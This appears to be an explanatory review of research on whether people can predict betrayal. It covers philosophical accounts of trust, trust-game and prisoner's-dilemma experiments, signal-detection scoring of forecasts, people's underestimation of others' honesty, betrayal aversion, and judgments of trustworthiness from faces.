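# Can people tell in advance who will betray them? The evidence on predicting breach of trust

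## What betrayal is and how its prediction is scored

Trust means making oneself vulnerable to another's choice in the expectation that the other will not exploit it. The person who takes this risk is the trustor, and the person trusted is the trustee. Betrayal, or breach of trust, is a choice by the trustee to exploit that vulnerability. People who give a clerk the key to a safe, lend money or tell a friend a secret would like to know beforehand whether they will be betrayed. Philosophers have debated what trust is, economists have designed games in which strangers can cheat one another for small sums, and psychologists have measured how well people guess who will cheat. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether people can predict betrayal by AI systems, which are now given work that people cannot fully check.

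### Trust, reliance and betrayal

A person can rely on someone without trusting them. The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, the neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits, not on his good will towards them. In Baier's other example, somebody has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers who no longer trust their fellow shoppers may still rely on them and keep buying food there, because they expect new security guards to frighten the poisoner off.

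Baier first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", then extends the definition to include a mere lack of good will. She also describes trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something valued and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. This creates a risk because the position that allows someone to care for a child or a reputation also allows them to harm it.

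The political scientist Russell Hardin instead based trust on what he called encapsulated interest. In his account, people trust a partner when they judge that the partner wants the relationship to continue and therefore has an interest in taking their interests seriously. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces the passage from his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*. A forecaster using Baier's account has to gauge the partner's attitude, while one using Hardin's can ask what the partner would lose if the relationship ended, which is often easier to find out.

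Both accounts have been criticized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* challenges Hardin's with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them near him to daydream about. He encapsulates enough of their interests to count as trustworthy on Hardin's account, but the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The same entry reports the objections to Baier that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a con artist relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, a chapter in a volume that Hardin edited, reports Lawrence Becker's complaint that calculating trust reduces to knowledge and power, but rejects it as too simple. Predicting breaches doesn't require settling this dispute, because a forecast that a trustee will not exploit someone is correct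 whether the trustee refrains out of kindness or self-interest.

People sometimes act in a trusting way while expecting the worst. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophical paper, describes a climber who, with nothing else to hold, grabs the hand of a partner he distrusts, and soldiers who surrender though they are fairly sure the enemy will shoot them. Handing something over therefore does not prove that a person expected honesty, so researchers who want to know what the person expected have to ask separately.

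The same paper, *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, argues that betrayal is possible only in relationships partly constituted by loyalty. Baier had written that the trusting can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", but the paper argues that most later philosophers overlooked the possibility of being let down without being betrayed. An author who promises a journal an article and misses the deadline has let the editor down, while one who writes the article and sends it to a rival journal has betrayed the editor, because their joint undertaking required some loyalty.

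Experimenters use "betrayal" more broadly. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, apply it to an anonymous stranger who takes the larger of two payments at the trustor's expense. This broad sense is more practical for counting betrayals because an observer can record a choice but not loyalty. However, it covers both a stranger who pockets twenty dollars and an old friend who sells a secret, and people who can predict one may not be able to predict the other.

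According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trusting someone requires relying on them to be both competent and willing. Even in the broad sense of betrayal, only a failure of willingness can count. A climbing partner who loses his grip on the rope, or a passer-by who misreads her watch and tells a stranger the wrong time, fails in competence. Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of failure are hard to distinguish, since a lender who sees a missed payment may not know whether the borrower was unable or unwilling to pay.

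Betrayal also differs from lying. In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues contrast betrayal with "just lying", and their examples of deception are fake product reviews, false testimony in court and untrue essays that volunteers write for an experiment. None of these requires a prior bond between the two parties. Their data come from Diplomacy, a board game in which each player runs a European power, negotiates by private message and then orders support or attacks. They count two players as friends once each has supported the other at least once, and they count a betrayal when at least two attacks follow. A player can meet that definition without writing anything false.

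### Two games with something to steal

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the trust game. Later versions derive from the one in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). According to EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, which has the same title, both players receive $10. The first player may send any part of their $10 to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back.

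Many studies reduce this to two yes-or-no choices. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, gives an example in which the trustor has $10 and can keep it or send it to the trustee. If the trustor sends it, the sum becomes $40, and the trustee either splits it evenly or keeps it all. A purely selfish trustee keeps the $40. A trustor who foresees this keeps the $10 and the trustee gets nothing, so both end up with less than the $20 they could each have had.

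In the example, if a share *p* of trustees split the money, sending it earns $20 × *p* on average, so sending beats keeping once *p* exceeds one half. The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, each player got $10 if the trustor declined the risk and $15 if the trustee honoured the trust, while a betrayal left $8 for the trustor and $22 for the trustee. A trustor in that game risks $2 to gain $5, and breaks even when two in seven trustees are honest. Bohnet and Zeckhauser also cite Snijders and Keren's index of the trustee's temptation, which divides the trustee's extra gain from betrayal by the difference between the two players' payoffs after a betrayal. The index is 0.5 in both games (20/40 and 7/14), so by that measure the trustees are equally tempted, even though the trustors face quite different risks.

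In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at once, and each can exploit the other. Suppose each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting always earns a player more, $5 rather than $3 if the other cooperates and $1 rather than nothing if the other defects. Yet both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. This game is a less precise test of betrayal than the trust game, because a player may defect out of greed or because she expects the other to defect and wants to avoid earning nothing. The trustee in a trust game does not have that second motive, since the trustor has already taken the risk by the time the trustee's choice counts.

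The temptation and the loss in the games are real because players take home the money. The games also let researchers learn what a trustee would have done if a trustor who refused had sent the money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had every trustee commit to a choice in case the partner sent it. People rarely get that information in ordinary life. Someone who declines to lend never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid the loan, and Fetchenhauer and colleagues make the same point about distrust in general.

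Berg and colleagues designed their game to exclude reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment, so that only the trustee's own inclination could explain a returned payment. This also excludes nearly everything Hardin's account depends on, because a trustee who will never meet the trustor again has no relationship to preserve. The sums at stake are small. The trustee in the basic game has also not sought the trustor's confidence, and has had no chance to court the victim or build a false record, which is how fraudsters and spies spend most of their working time. Results from these games therefore apply most directly to chance dealings between strangers, and to planned betrayal only by extension.

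### Scoring a forecast

In a hypothetical group of 100 partners, 25 will betray and 75 will not. The base rate of betrayal, meaning the share of betrayers in the group, is 25%. A judge labels each partner "suspect" or "clear". The four possible outcomes are suspecting a betrayer, clearing a betrayer, suspecting a trustworthy partner and clearing a trustworthy partner.

The most familiar score, the percentage correct, is also the easiest to misread. If 75 of 100 partners are trustworthy, a judge who suspects nobody scores 75% without catching a single betrayer. This failure can be seen by reporting two other figures. The betrayer detection rate is the share of actual betrayers whom the judge suspects, and the false alarm rate is the share of trustworthy people whom the judge suspects. Both are zero for a judge who suspects nobody.

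Suppose another judge, who has some insight, suspects 10 of the 25 betrayers and 15 of the 75 others. Her detection rate is 40% and her false alarm rate is 20%, so she does better than chance, and a betrayer is twice as likely as an honest partner to be suspected. But she is right about only 70 of the 100 people (10 betrayers and 60 others), five fewer than the judge who trusted everyone without looking. Of the 25 people she suspects, 15 are innocent.

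A score for discrimination has to separate her insight from her general readiness to suspect. The usual one is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half converts to 0, 84% to about 1 and 16% to about −1. The formula assumes that the impressions betrayers and honest people make on the judge follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge suspects everyone whose impression passes some cut-off. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. A judge who cannot tell the groups apart has a d′ of 0. The judge with insight has a d′ of z(0.40) − z(0.20) = −0.25 + 0.84, or about 0.59.

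The odds ratio also measures discrimination, but without assuming bell curves. It divides the odds that the judge suspects a betrayer (10 to 15) by the odds that she suspects an honest partner (15 to 60), which gives 2.7. A value of 1 means no discrimination.

If the same judge becomes warier and lowers her cut-off, she might suspect 18 betrayers and 37 others. The table compares her two results with those of the judge who suspects nobody and the average result of a judge who picks 20 people at random.

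| Judge | Betrayers suspected (of 25) | Others suspected (of 75) | Percentage correct | d′ | Odds ratio | Betrayers among those suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects nobody | 0 | 0 | 75% | undefined | undefined | none suspected |
| Draws 20 names | 5 | 15 | 65% | 0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Has some insight | 10 | 15 | 70% | 0.59 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Same insight, warier | 18 | 37 | 56% | 0.60 | 2.6 | 33% |

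Her d′ and odds ratio barely change when she becomes warier, but her percentage correct drops by 14 points. A single judge's record over 100 partners is weak evidence. Someone who picked 25 of them at random would catch ten or more betrayers about 4% of the time, which is one reason experiments pool the judgments of many people.

The table's last column is the predictive value, the probability that a person whom the judge suspects really is a betrayer. It follows from Bayes' rule, with *b* for the base rate, *D* for the detection rate and *F* for the false alarm rate:

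predictive value = (*b* × *D*) / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

If the judge with some insight suspects someone, the probability that the person will betray is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.15), or 40%, up from 25% before her judgment. If she clears someone, the probability falls to 20%, since 15 of the 75 people she clears will betray.

Because *b* enters the formula, the same skill produces very different scores in different populations. When half of her partners betray, her predictive value is 67% and her percentage correct is 60%. When one in twenty betrays, her predictive value falls to just under 10%, while her percentage correct rises to 78%. An accuracy figure from an experiment with equal numbers of betrayers and honest people therefore does not apply to a workplace where betrayal is rare.

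How useful her verdicts are also depends on the stakes. Honest people make up 60% of those she suspects and 80% of those she clears. In the game where $10 becomes $40, trust pays once half the partners are honest, so a trustor who wants the most money should send the $10 even to people she suspects. A parent choosing a babysitter might insist on 99%, and would then have to turn away even those she clears. Her advice changes a decision only if the required share of honest partners is between 60% and 80%.

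### Three questions that need separate answers

"Can people predict betrayal?" runs together three abilities that need not go with one another.

To test whether people know the base rate of betrayal, researchers compare average expectations with average behaviour. They don't use d′ for this, because someone may correctly estimate that 25 in 100 people will betray and still name the wrong 25.

A cynic who believes that 60 in 100 people will betray, far above the true rate, may still rank the real betrayers among the most likely to do so. Detection and false alarm rates, d′ and the odds ratio are the right measures of this ability to tell individuals apart.

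Whether people can tell when a known partner will betray them is a question about one relationship over time. An ally who will eventually attack may give honest support for months beforehand, so knowing that he is treacherous does not reveal when he will attack. Niculae and colleagues separate the two questions in their Diplomacy data by asking first whether a friendship will break at all and then whether the break is imminent. On the first task, 48% of the game seasons they examined came from friendships that ended in betrayal. The players were right 52% of the time, the same score they would have got by never predicting betrayal, and their forecasts had zero correlation with the outcomes. The second task used only the friendships that ended in betrayal. There, 14% of the seasons came immediately before the attack, and the players identified none of them. These zeros are presumably due partly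 to how the researchers inferred the forecasts, since they counted a player who still treated an ally as a friend as expecting no attack.

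## How often people expect betrayal and when they take the risk

A person who knows nothing about a partner can still estimate the risk of betrayal by guessing how many strangers betray others. This guess about the base rate also affects every later judgment of an individual, because the same suspicion is more likely to be wrong where betrayal is rare. People who overestimate how common betrayal is will therefore give too much weight to a bad impression, even if they are good at judging individuals.

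### Expected and actual honesty

In a draft chapter summarising many trust-game experiments, Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that about 75% of trustees honour trust, while participants' average estimate is 20 to 30 percentage points lower. They found the same error in the United States and Europe, among students and other adults, and among children aged eight to ten. In each of 51 seminars for senior managers of an international bank, the managers guessed at least 15 points too low. Because the managers all worked for the same bank, these results are closer to repeated measurements of one population than to 51 separate tests.

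Some individual experiments have found larger gaps. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, describes two that Fetchenhauer and Dunning published in 2009. In the first, participants could keep $5 or send it to a partner, who would then receive $20 and could return $10 or nothing. On average, participants thought there was a 45% chance that their partner would return $10, but 79% of partners did. In the second experiment, which used euros, the figures were 59% and 90%.

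In an experiment that Fetchenhauer and Dunning reported in *Why So Cynical?* (2010), people underestimated how many trustees were trustworthy, whether or not they earned money for accurate answers. This suggests that they weren't giving low estimates just to seem worldly. Their average estimate was 52% and the true share was 80%, according to *The Trust Gap*, a summary by the psychologist Jeremy Dean.

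Evans and Krueger (2017), in *Ambiguity and expectation-neglect in dilemmas of interpersonal trust*, found a much smaller gap among American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The study used 24 versions of the trust game with different payoffs. Trustors expected 40% to 44% of trustees to honour trust, depending on when they were asked, and 48% of a separate group of trustees did so. In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, only 9 of 31 trustees honoured trust, so a guess of about half would have been too optimistic, but they did not ask what trustors expected.

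| Game | Average expectation | Trustees who honoured trust | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 becomes $20 (2009) | 45% | 79% | 34 |
| €7.50 becomes €30 (2009) | 59% | 90% | 31 |
| €7.50 becomes €30, trustees on video (2010) | 52% | 80% | 28 |
| 24 versions, online (2017) | 40–44% | 48% | 4–8 |
| Sure $10 against $15 or $8 (2004) | not asked | 29% | unknown |

The expectations in the table differ by less than 20 points, while the actual rates differ by 61. People seem to guess that roughly half of trustees will honour trust, whatever the game, so they are too pessimistic in some games and too optimistic in others. They can do better when they see many games side by side. In an earlier study with the same 24 versions, Evans and Krueger's participants expected between 32% and 64% of trustees to honour trust, depending on the version, and the actual rates ran from 31% to 72%. Most of this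 variation came from how much the trustee stood to gain by betrayal.

Temptation does not explain why honesty was so rare in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game, because the trustees in the $5 game were equally tempted, according to Snijders and Keren's index. One possible reason is that betrayal did less harm. The victim still got $8 instead of $10, whereas a victim in the $5 game lost everything, and a trustee may find it easier to take money from someone who loses little. Privacy may also matter, since Dunning and colleagues report that fewer trustees honour trust when their choice is completely private.

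Over-optimism would be less surprising in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a partner may defect out of fear as well as greed. Dunning and colleagues gave a game close to this to 121 students and later to 97 more. The first group expected 39% of their partners to cooperate, and 31% of the group cooperated themselves. In the second group, the figures were 34% and 36%. The students' own choices are a poor measure of what their partners would have done, because only the students could choose a safe $5. Taken at face value, they suggest that the forecasts were slightly too hopeful in the first group and about right in the second.

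The averages also include people who expect too much of others. In *The Right Amount of Trust* (2009), the economists Butler, Giuliano and Guiso report that players' own trustworthiness in a trust game correlates strongly with how trustworthy they expect others to be. Highly trustworthy people tend to assume that others are like them, so they take too many risks. In the study's survey, people who trusted more were cheated more often by banks and when buying second-hand goods.

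Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, defend this projection as a reasonable shortcut because most people resemble most other people. But the researchers expect it to help only a little, because a trustor has to project twice, first imagining what she would do as the trustee and then assuming the other person would do the same. Projection also cannot explain the low average estimates. If most people are honest and assume that others are like them, they should expect honesty.

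### Learning only from the people one trusts

Fetchenhauer and Dunning argue that estimates of other people's trustworthiness are low because people find out when someone they trusted cheats them, but rarely find out when a stranger they refused to trust would have been honest.

To see how far this could distort a person's view, suppose that 80% of strangers are honest, and that each of many people trusts one stranger after another until the first betrayal, then never trusts a stranger again. One in five of these people meets a cheat at the first attempt and has only that experience to go on. The rest have at least one good experience before they stop. The share of honest partners in each person's experience averages only 60%.

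Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested the idea with 120 participants and 56 short videos of trustees. Participants first estimated what share of the people in the videos would honour trust. They then watched the videos one by one and decided each time whether to keep €7.50 or send it to that person, who would receive €30. One group never learned what the trustees had chosen. A second group learned a trustee's choice only after deciding to send the money, as usually happens in life. A third group learned every trustee's choice, even when they had kept the money. Afterwards, all three groups estimated the share again.

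Only the third group corrected its estimate, which rose to 71%, according to Dean, and its members sent the money about 70% of the time. The other two groups did not notice that their scepticism was unwarranted. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write in their chapter that the bias "vanished" in the third group, but the original paper's abstract reports only that cynicism was lower there, and by Dean's figures the group's estimate was still nine points too low.

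The second group's failure is harder to explain than it appears. A participant who sent money to half of the trustees would have seen about 22 of those 28 people share it, which is strong evidence against an estimate of 52% unless she was unusually good at picking honest people. She may have believed she was, and so gone on thinking that most of the people she had refused were cheats. If so, people need to see how those they distrust behave before they will accept that their distrust was mistaken.

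Krueger and colleagues argue from the same asymmetry that trusting is partly a way to learn, because people who often trust others end up with more accurate expectations, while those who rarely do get no evidence that could prove them wrong.

A rival explanation is that the pessimism is useful. Haselton and Nettle, in *The Paranoid Optimist*, develop error management theory, which predicts biased judgment wherever one of two possible mistakes did more harm than the other over evolutionary history. If trusting a cheat harmed our ancestors more than turning away an honest partner, people who overestimated cheating may have fared better than people who judged it accurately. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) similarly propose that blanket cynicism may protect people today who would otherwise fall for others' tricks. In their cross-cultural data, more competent people were cynical only where their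 surroundings warranted it, while less competent people were cynical regardless.

But people can avoid the more harmful mistake without holding a false belief. Someone who knows that 80% of strangers are honest can still refuse to trust whenever a betrayal would be ruinous. The participants in these games also take the risk more often than their own estimates justify, which is the opposite of what a protective bias should produce.

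It isn't clear that trusting too much costs people more today than trusting too little. Butler, Giuliano and Guiso find that people with intermediate levels of trust have the highest incomes. They estimate that too little trust lowers income about as much as too much, and that either loss is roughly the same as from not going to college. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite American and German studies in which more trusting people had higher incomes up to nine years later, but also a 2025 study that found no significant effect.

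These findings concern modern incomes, so they cannot refute a claim about our ancestors' losses. The video experiment cannot either, because 56 rounds of evidence might still overcome an inherited bias. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* includes a conference summary in which Fetchenhauer and colleagues treat the two explanations as compatible, with error management explaining why people evolved to be pessimistic and one-sided feedback explaining why a particular person stays pessimistic.

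### The odds at which trust pays

Whether a low estimate costs anything depends on the payoffs. Let S be the sure payoff from refusing to trust, G the payoff if the trustee honours trust, and B the payoff if the trustee betrays it. If the trustee honours trust with probability *p*, the trustor earns *p*G + (1 − *p*)B on average. Trusting breaks even when this equals S:

*p*G + (1 − *p*)B = S

*p*(G − B) = S − B

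*p*\* = (S − B) / (G − B)

The numerator is what the trustor stands to lose, and the denominator is the difference between the good and the bad outcome. For someone who can keep $10 or risk it for $20 or nothing, *p*\* is (10 − 0) / (20 − 0), or one half. Someone who lends $100 and gets back $105 or nothing needs a borrower who is at least 100/105, or about 95%, likely to repay.

Misjudging how often people prove trustworthy loses money only when the threshold for taking the risk lies between the expected rate and the true rate. In the $5 game, the threshold is 50%, the average expectation was 45% and the true rate was 79%. A trustor who acted on that expectation would keep the $5, although sending it earned $7.90 on average. In the $100 loan, a lender should refuse whether they expect 50% or 79% of borrowers to repay, because the threshold is above both rates.

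The formula assumes that the trustor cares only about average earnings, but most people want better than break-even odds before they gamble. In the 2009 experiments, Fetchenhauer and Dunning asked participants what chance of winning they would need to bet the same stake on a lottery. The average answers were 62% and 75%, though 50% was enough to break even.

### Whether betrayal is worse than bad luck

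Bohnet and Zeckhauser suspected that people want even better odds when another person, rather than chance, may cause the loss. They called this betrayal aversion. In their terms, *p*\* should depend on the value a person places on each outcome instead of its dollar amount. If being cheated hurts in itself, B is worth less to the trustor than its cash value, so the trustor needs a higher probability of honesty to take the risk.

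They tested this with 145 students, using a sure $10 and a risky option that paid $15 or $8. For one group, a lottery decided which amount the risky option paid. A second group faced the same lottery, but the result also determined how much a passive partner received. A third group played a trust game with the same payments, in which the partner decided. Any dislike of risk should affect the answers of all three groups, and any concern about the partner's earnings should affect those of the second and third. A fear of betrayal could affect only the third group's answers, because only in that group did the partner choose the outcome.

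Participants named the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they would take the risk, which Bohnet and Zeckhauser call the minimum acceptable probability. The real probability was already fixed but hidden. A participant whose minimum was no higher than the real probability took the risk, and everyone else received $10. In the trust game, the real probability was the share of trustees in the session who had chosen to honour trust, about 29% overall. For the lotteries, the researchers used an urn of 100 marbles, 29 of them white.

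This procedure gives participants no reason to misstate their minimum, because their answer cannot change the real probability. Overstating it may exclude them from a gamble they would like, and understating it may force them into one they would not. But Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that a truthful answer is strictly better than any other only for someone who thinks the real probability might be close to their minimum. A trustor who is sure that at least 80% of trustees are honest loses nothing by answering 30% or 60%.

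The average minimum was 37% in the private lottery, 32% in the lottery with a passive partner and 54% in the trust game. The two lotteries did not differ significantly from each other, but the trust game's minimum was significantly higher than both. If people value money in proportion to its amount, a minimum of 54% implies that being cheated and left with $8 felt about as bad as being left with $4.13. The 32% minimum implies that losing the lottery with a passive partner, which also left the player with $8, felt about as bad as being left with $7.65. By this estimate, betrayal felt roughly $3.50 worse than losing by chance, in a game where the trustor could lose only $2.

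Participants may have made the same choices because they disliked giving up control to another person, judging that person's character, or owing their gain to someone's kindness, rather than because they feared betrayal. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concede that their data cannot rule out these explanations. They prefer betrayal aversion because, in other experiments, employers paid for the chance to punish employees who had abused their trust, which a dislike of giving up control would not explain.

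Later results conflict. Evans and Krueger list three studies in which people were less willing to trust than to gamble, including one by Bohnet and colleagues in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They also list three studies with the opposite result. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* that one of the first three, by Hong and Bohnet (2007), only partly replicated the original finding.

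Fetchenhauer and Dunning's own experiment is among those that found the opposite. They had 77 students decide as trustees whether to return $10 out of $20, and 62% chose to return it. They then sorted nearly all of these trustees into two pools, in which 80% and 46% had returned the money. Each of 75 trustors learned the true odds for their pool and decided whether to send $5 to a trustee and whether to bet $5 on an urn with the same odds.

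When the chance of a good outcome was 80%, trustors treated the two risks much alike, with 70% sending the money and 78% betting on the urn. When the chance was 46%, only 29% bet on the urn, which was sensible because a $5 bet returned $4.60 on average. But 54% sent the money to a trustee at the same odds. This difference is the opposite of what betrayal aversion predicts, though its size is uncertain because the pool had only 35 trustors, of whom 19 sent the money and 10 bet on the urn.

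Fetchenhauer and Dunning attribute the conflict to how the two teams asked the question. People who name a minimum probability are setting the terms on which they would enter a trust game, and they can stay out without slighting anyone. But when people must say yes or no to a particular partner, they cannot say no without showing distrust.

One of their experiments supports this. When participants were told they had already been assigned a partner, more than 60% sent the money, although on average they expected fewer than 40% of trustees to share it. When participants would get a partner only if they sent the money, about 35% sent it. The payoffs and the possible betrayal were the same in both cases.

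A trustee who was refused also got nothing in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game but $10 in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's, so refusing may have seemed meaner in the first game. Fetchenhauer and Dunning doubt this matters. They cite lottery experiments by Bolton and Ockenfels in which 46% of participants gambled when playing safe left another person with nothing, and 48% when it left that person with an equal share.

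A larger online experiment also found more trust than gambling, though the difference was smaller. Evans and Krueger gave 200 people a series of 24 choices, either all trust games with real partners or all lotteries with matching probabilities and payoffs. People took the risk in 52% of the trust games and 44% of the lotteries. Unlike in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's results, the probability of a good outcome mattered more in the trust games. Each extra percentage point raised the odds of trusting by about 8% and the odds of gambling by about 4%. Seeing 24 different probabilities in a row may have drawn more attention to them than a single choice did.

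Betrayal may well hurt more than bad luck, but the prospect of it may not deter many people from trusting. Participants say they would feel betrayed if a partner kept the money. But how betrayed they expect to feel does not correlate with whether they trust, according to research cited by Dunning and colleagues, including *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020). The evidence for betrayal aversion is strongest in studies where people set their terms in advance, and weak in studies where they face a specific partner.

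### Trusting against one's own forecast

In their 2009 experiments, Fetchenhauer and Dunning recorded each participant's estimate of the partner's honesty and the minimum probability of winning at which the participant would bet on a lottery. Only about 30% gave an estimate that reached their own minimum, yet 64% sent the money in the first experiment and 56% in the second. Many participants therefore trusted for some reason other than their own forecast, though the partners turned out to be honest often enough to justify it.

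Dunning and his colleagues believe that these people were obeying a norm. Refusing to trust someone implies that the person is dishonest, and most people feel they ought not to insult a stranger this way. In *Why People Trust* (2019), Dunning, Fetchenhauer and Schlösser describe such people as "giving in" to social pressure more than giving.

If respect for the partner's character drives trust, people should trust less when character cannot affect the outcome. Dunning and colleagues tested this by making some partners flip a coin to decide whether to return the money. The coin slightly improved the trustor's chances, but the share who sent the money fell from 67% to 44%. Participants also thought it less rude to keep their $5 when a coin would decide.

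The game that resembled a prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as a trust game that the same students played. In the two groups, 63% and 56% trusted their partners in the trust game, but only 31% and 36% cooperated when the researchers described the choice as a simultaneous move. The students were somewhat more pessimistic about their partners in the prisoner's dilemma, but not enough to explain the difference. Other people who read the instructions compared the prisoner's dilemma to poker or roulette, and the trust game to doing someone a favour.

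Trustors' feelings also suggest that they trust out of obligation. Across several of the team's experiments, how tense or guilty people felt about refusing explained 13% of the variation in trust, compared with 9% for their expectation of being repaid and 0.3% for their tolerance of risk. In one paper, 41% of those who trusted said they did not want to or were ambivalent about it, while only 18% said they should not or were ambivalent about whether they should. These feelings are self-reported and leave most of the variation unexplained. But concern for reputation seems unlikely to be the cause, since people trusted just as often when their choice was completely private.

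Krueger and colleagues object that trusting strangers cannot be a general social norm. If it were, people who always trusted would be easy to exploit, and third parties would punish people who refused to trust. They cite a 2011 study by Bicchieri and colleagues as evidence that third parties do not do this. They accept that people who trust are regarded as more moral, but leave open whether norms make people trust too much once other motives are accounted for.

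The lack of punishment for distrust counts against the claim that society enforces trust. It counts less against Dunning's account, in which people feel uncomfortable refusing to trust someone even when nobody will know. The coin experiment supports that narrower claim whether or not outsiders punish distrust.

Krueger and Evans offer another explanation, that people ignore their forecasts because the forecasts are vague and often do not come to mind. They tested this with 244 online participants who each made 24 trust decisions. Some estimated the trustees' honesty only after making all their decisions, some estimated it just before each decision, and some received a stated probability. For each one-point rise in expected honesty, the odds of trusting were about 0.8% higher in the first group, 6% higher in the second and 14% higher in the third.

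The overall rate of trust was 54% or 55% in all three groups. Thinking about the odds changed which risks people took without making them more cautious. This helps to explain why a forecast can have so little effect on a decision, but not why trust fell when a coin replaced the partner's choice. People may both forget to consider the odds and feel obliged to trust.

A norm can also exist even if people can exploit it. Dunning and colleagues point to research on financial advisers who disclose a conflict of interest. The disclosure should make the advice easier to reject, but it can make it harder, because a client who rejects it then seems to be accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

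## Judging trustworthiness from a face

Someone who has only an estimate of how many strangers are honest must give every stranger the same odds of being honest. To tell strangers apart, a trustor needs information about each one, and often the first information available is a face. People look at photographs before they interview a job applicant or answer a dating profile, and form an impression within moments.

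### What a trustworthy face is worth

In *Unfakeable Facial Configurations Affect Strategic Choices in Trust Games* (2012), Rezlescu and his colleagues measured how much more money people invest in someone who looks trustworthy. They used 20 computer-generated faces with no hair and neutral expressions. A computer model altered the features of each face to make two versions, one that people would tend to find more trustworthy and one that they would tend to find less so. Fifteen participants each played 40 one-round trust games, in which they could invest up to 100 "virtual pounds" in each face, believing that it stood for a real player. On average, they invested 62 in the trustworthy-looking versions and 44 in the others, a difference of 42%. With £5 at stake in each round, 20 other participants invested 40% more in the trustworthy-looking faces.

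The difference shrank to 6% when participants could also see how a partner had behaved in earlier games. They invested 67 in partners with a good record and 21 in partners with a bad one, while the face changed the amount by only about 3. But Rezlescu and colleagues had invented these records and made them clear-cut. The face might matter more when the record is patchy.

Photographs of real people have a similar effect. In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) altered photographs of real trustees so that each looked slightly more or slightly less trustworthy. The odds that a trustor sent money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking version of the same trustee. As evidence from outside the laboratory, Sutherland and Young (2022) cite research in which facial trustworthiness predicted consumers'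 choices and online lending, and Over and Cook cite effects on hiring, criminal sentencing and elections.

These effects depend on people broadly agreeing about who looks trustworthy. *Face evaluation*, a review by Alexander Todorov and others, reports that such judgments are surprisingly consistent over time and across cultures. It attributes them to resting features that resemble emotional expressions. A mouth that turns up slightly at rest can look like the start of a smile, and heavy brows can look like anger. The faces used by Rezlescu and colleagues fit this account. On a scale from 1 (angry) to 7 (happy), separate raters gave the trustworthy-looking versions 5.9 and the untrustworthy-looking ones 3.6. Researchers still dispute whether people are born with these associations or learn them.

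Individuals agree only weakly about which faces look trustworthy. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (2013), Nicholas Rule and his colleagues had groups of 40 to 50 students rate several sets of faces. The average correlation between two students' ratings ranged from .10 to .24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Averaging a whole group's ratings cancels most of the individual differences and produces a stable ranking. Sutherland, Rhodes and colleagues point out in *Do facial first impressions reflect a shared social reality?* that the leading models of facial impressions rest on such averages, although individual observers differ substantially.

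### Two measures of accuracy

People could agree about how trustworthy a face looks and still be wrong. Foo, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) tested accuracy by combining the available studies in two meta-analyses in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*. Across faces, how trustworthy people looked correlated with how trustworthy they were at .14. Across the people judging the faces, the effect was .27, and both figures were significantly above zero.

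Analyses across faces and analyses across perceivers differ because they answer different questions. In an analysis across faces, each face is one observation. Researchers usually average all the ratings of a face, then check whether the faces with higher averages belong to more trustworthy people. In an analysis across perceivers, each judge is one observation, and researchers check whether judges tend to score above chance.

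The second kind of effect can be large even when the judges have little skill, because it depends on how much their scores vary. Suppose judges average 54% correct where guessing would give 50%. If each judge sees 20 faces, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 11 points, so their 4-point advantage is about a third of a standard deviation. If each judge sees 100 faces, the standard deviation falls to 5 points and the same advantage is four fifths of a standard deviation, even though the judges are no better at reading faces.

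An analysis across perceivers can also make an accident look like skill. Suppose a researcher photographs ten honest and ten dishonest people, and the dishonest ones happen to have heavier brows. If people tend to distrust heavy brows, nearly every judge will beat chance. Recruiting more judges will make the result look more certain, even though it still rests on only 20 faces. Such accidents should favour the judges only about half the time, but they can inflate the average across studies if journals publish mostly the favourable results. The correlation across faces is a better guide for someone choosing which new strangers to trust.

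Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for. At .14, how trustworthy people look accounts for about 2% of the differences in how trustworthy they are. Squaring .27 gives 7%, but that figure describes how consistently judges beat chance, so it isn't a share of the differences in honesty.

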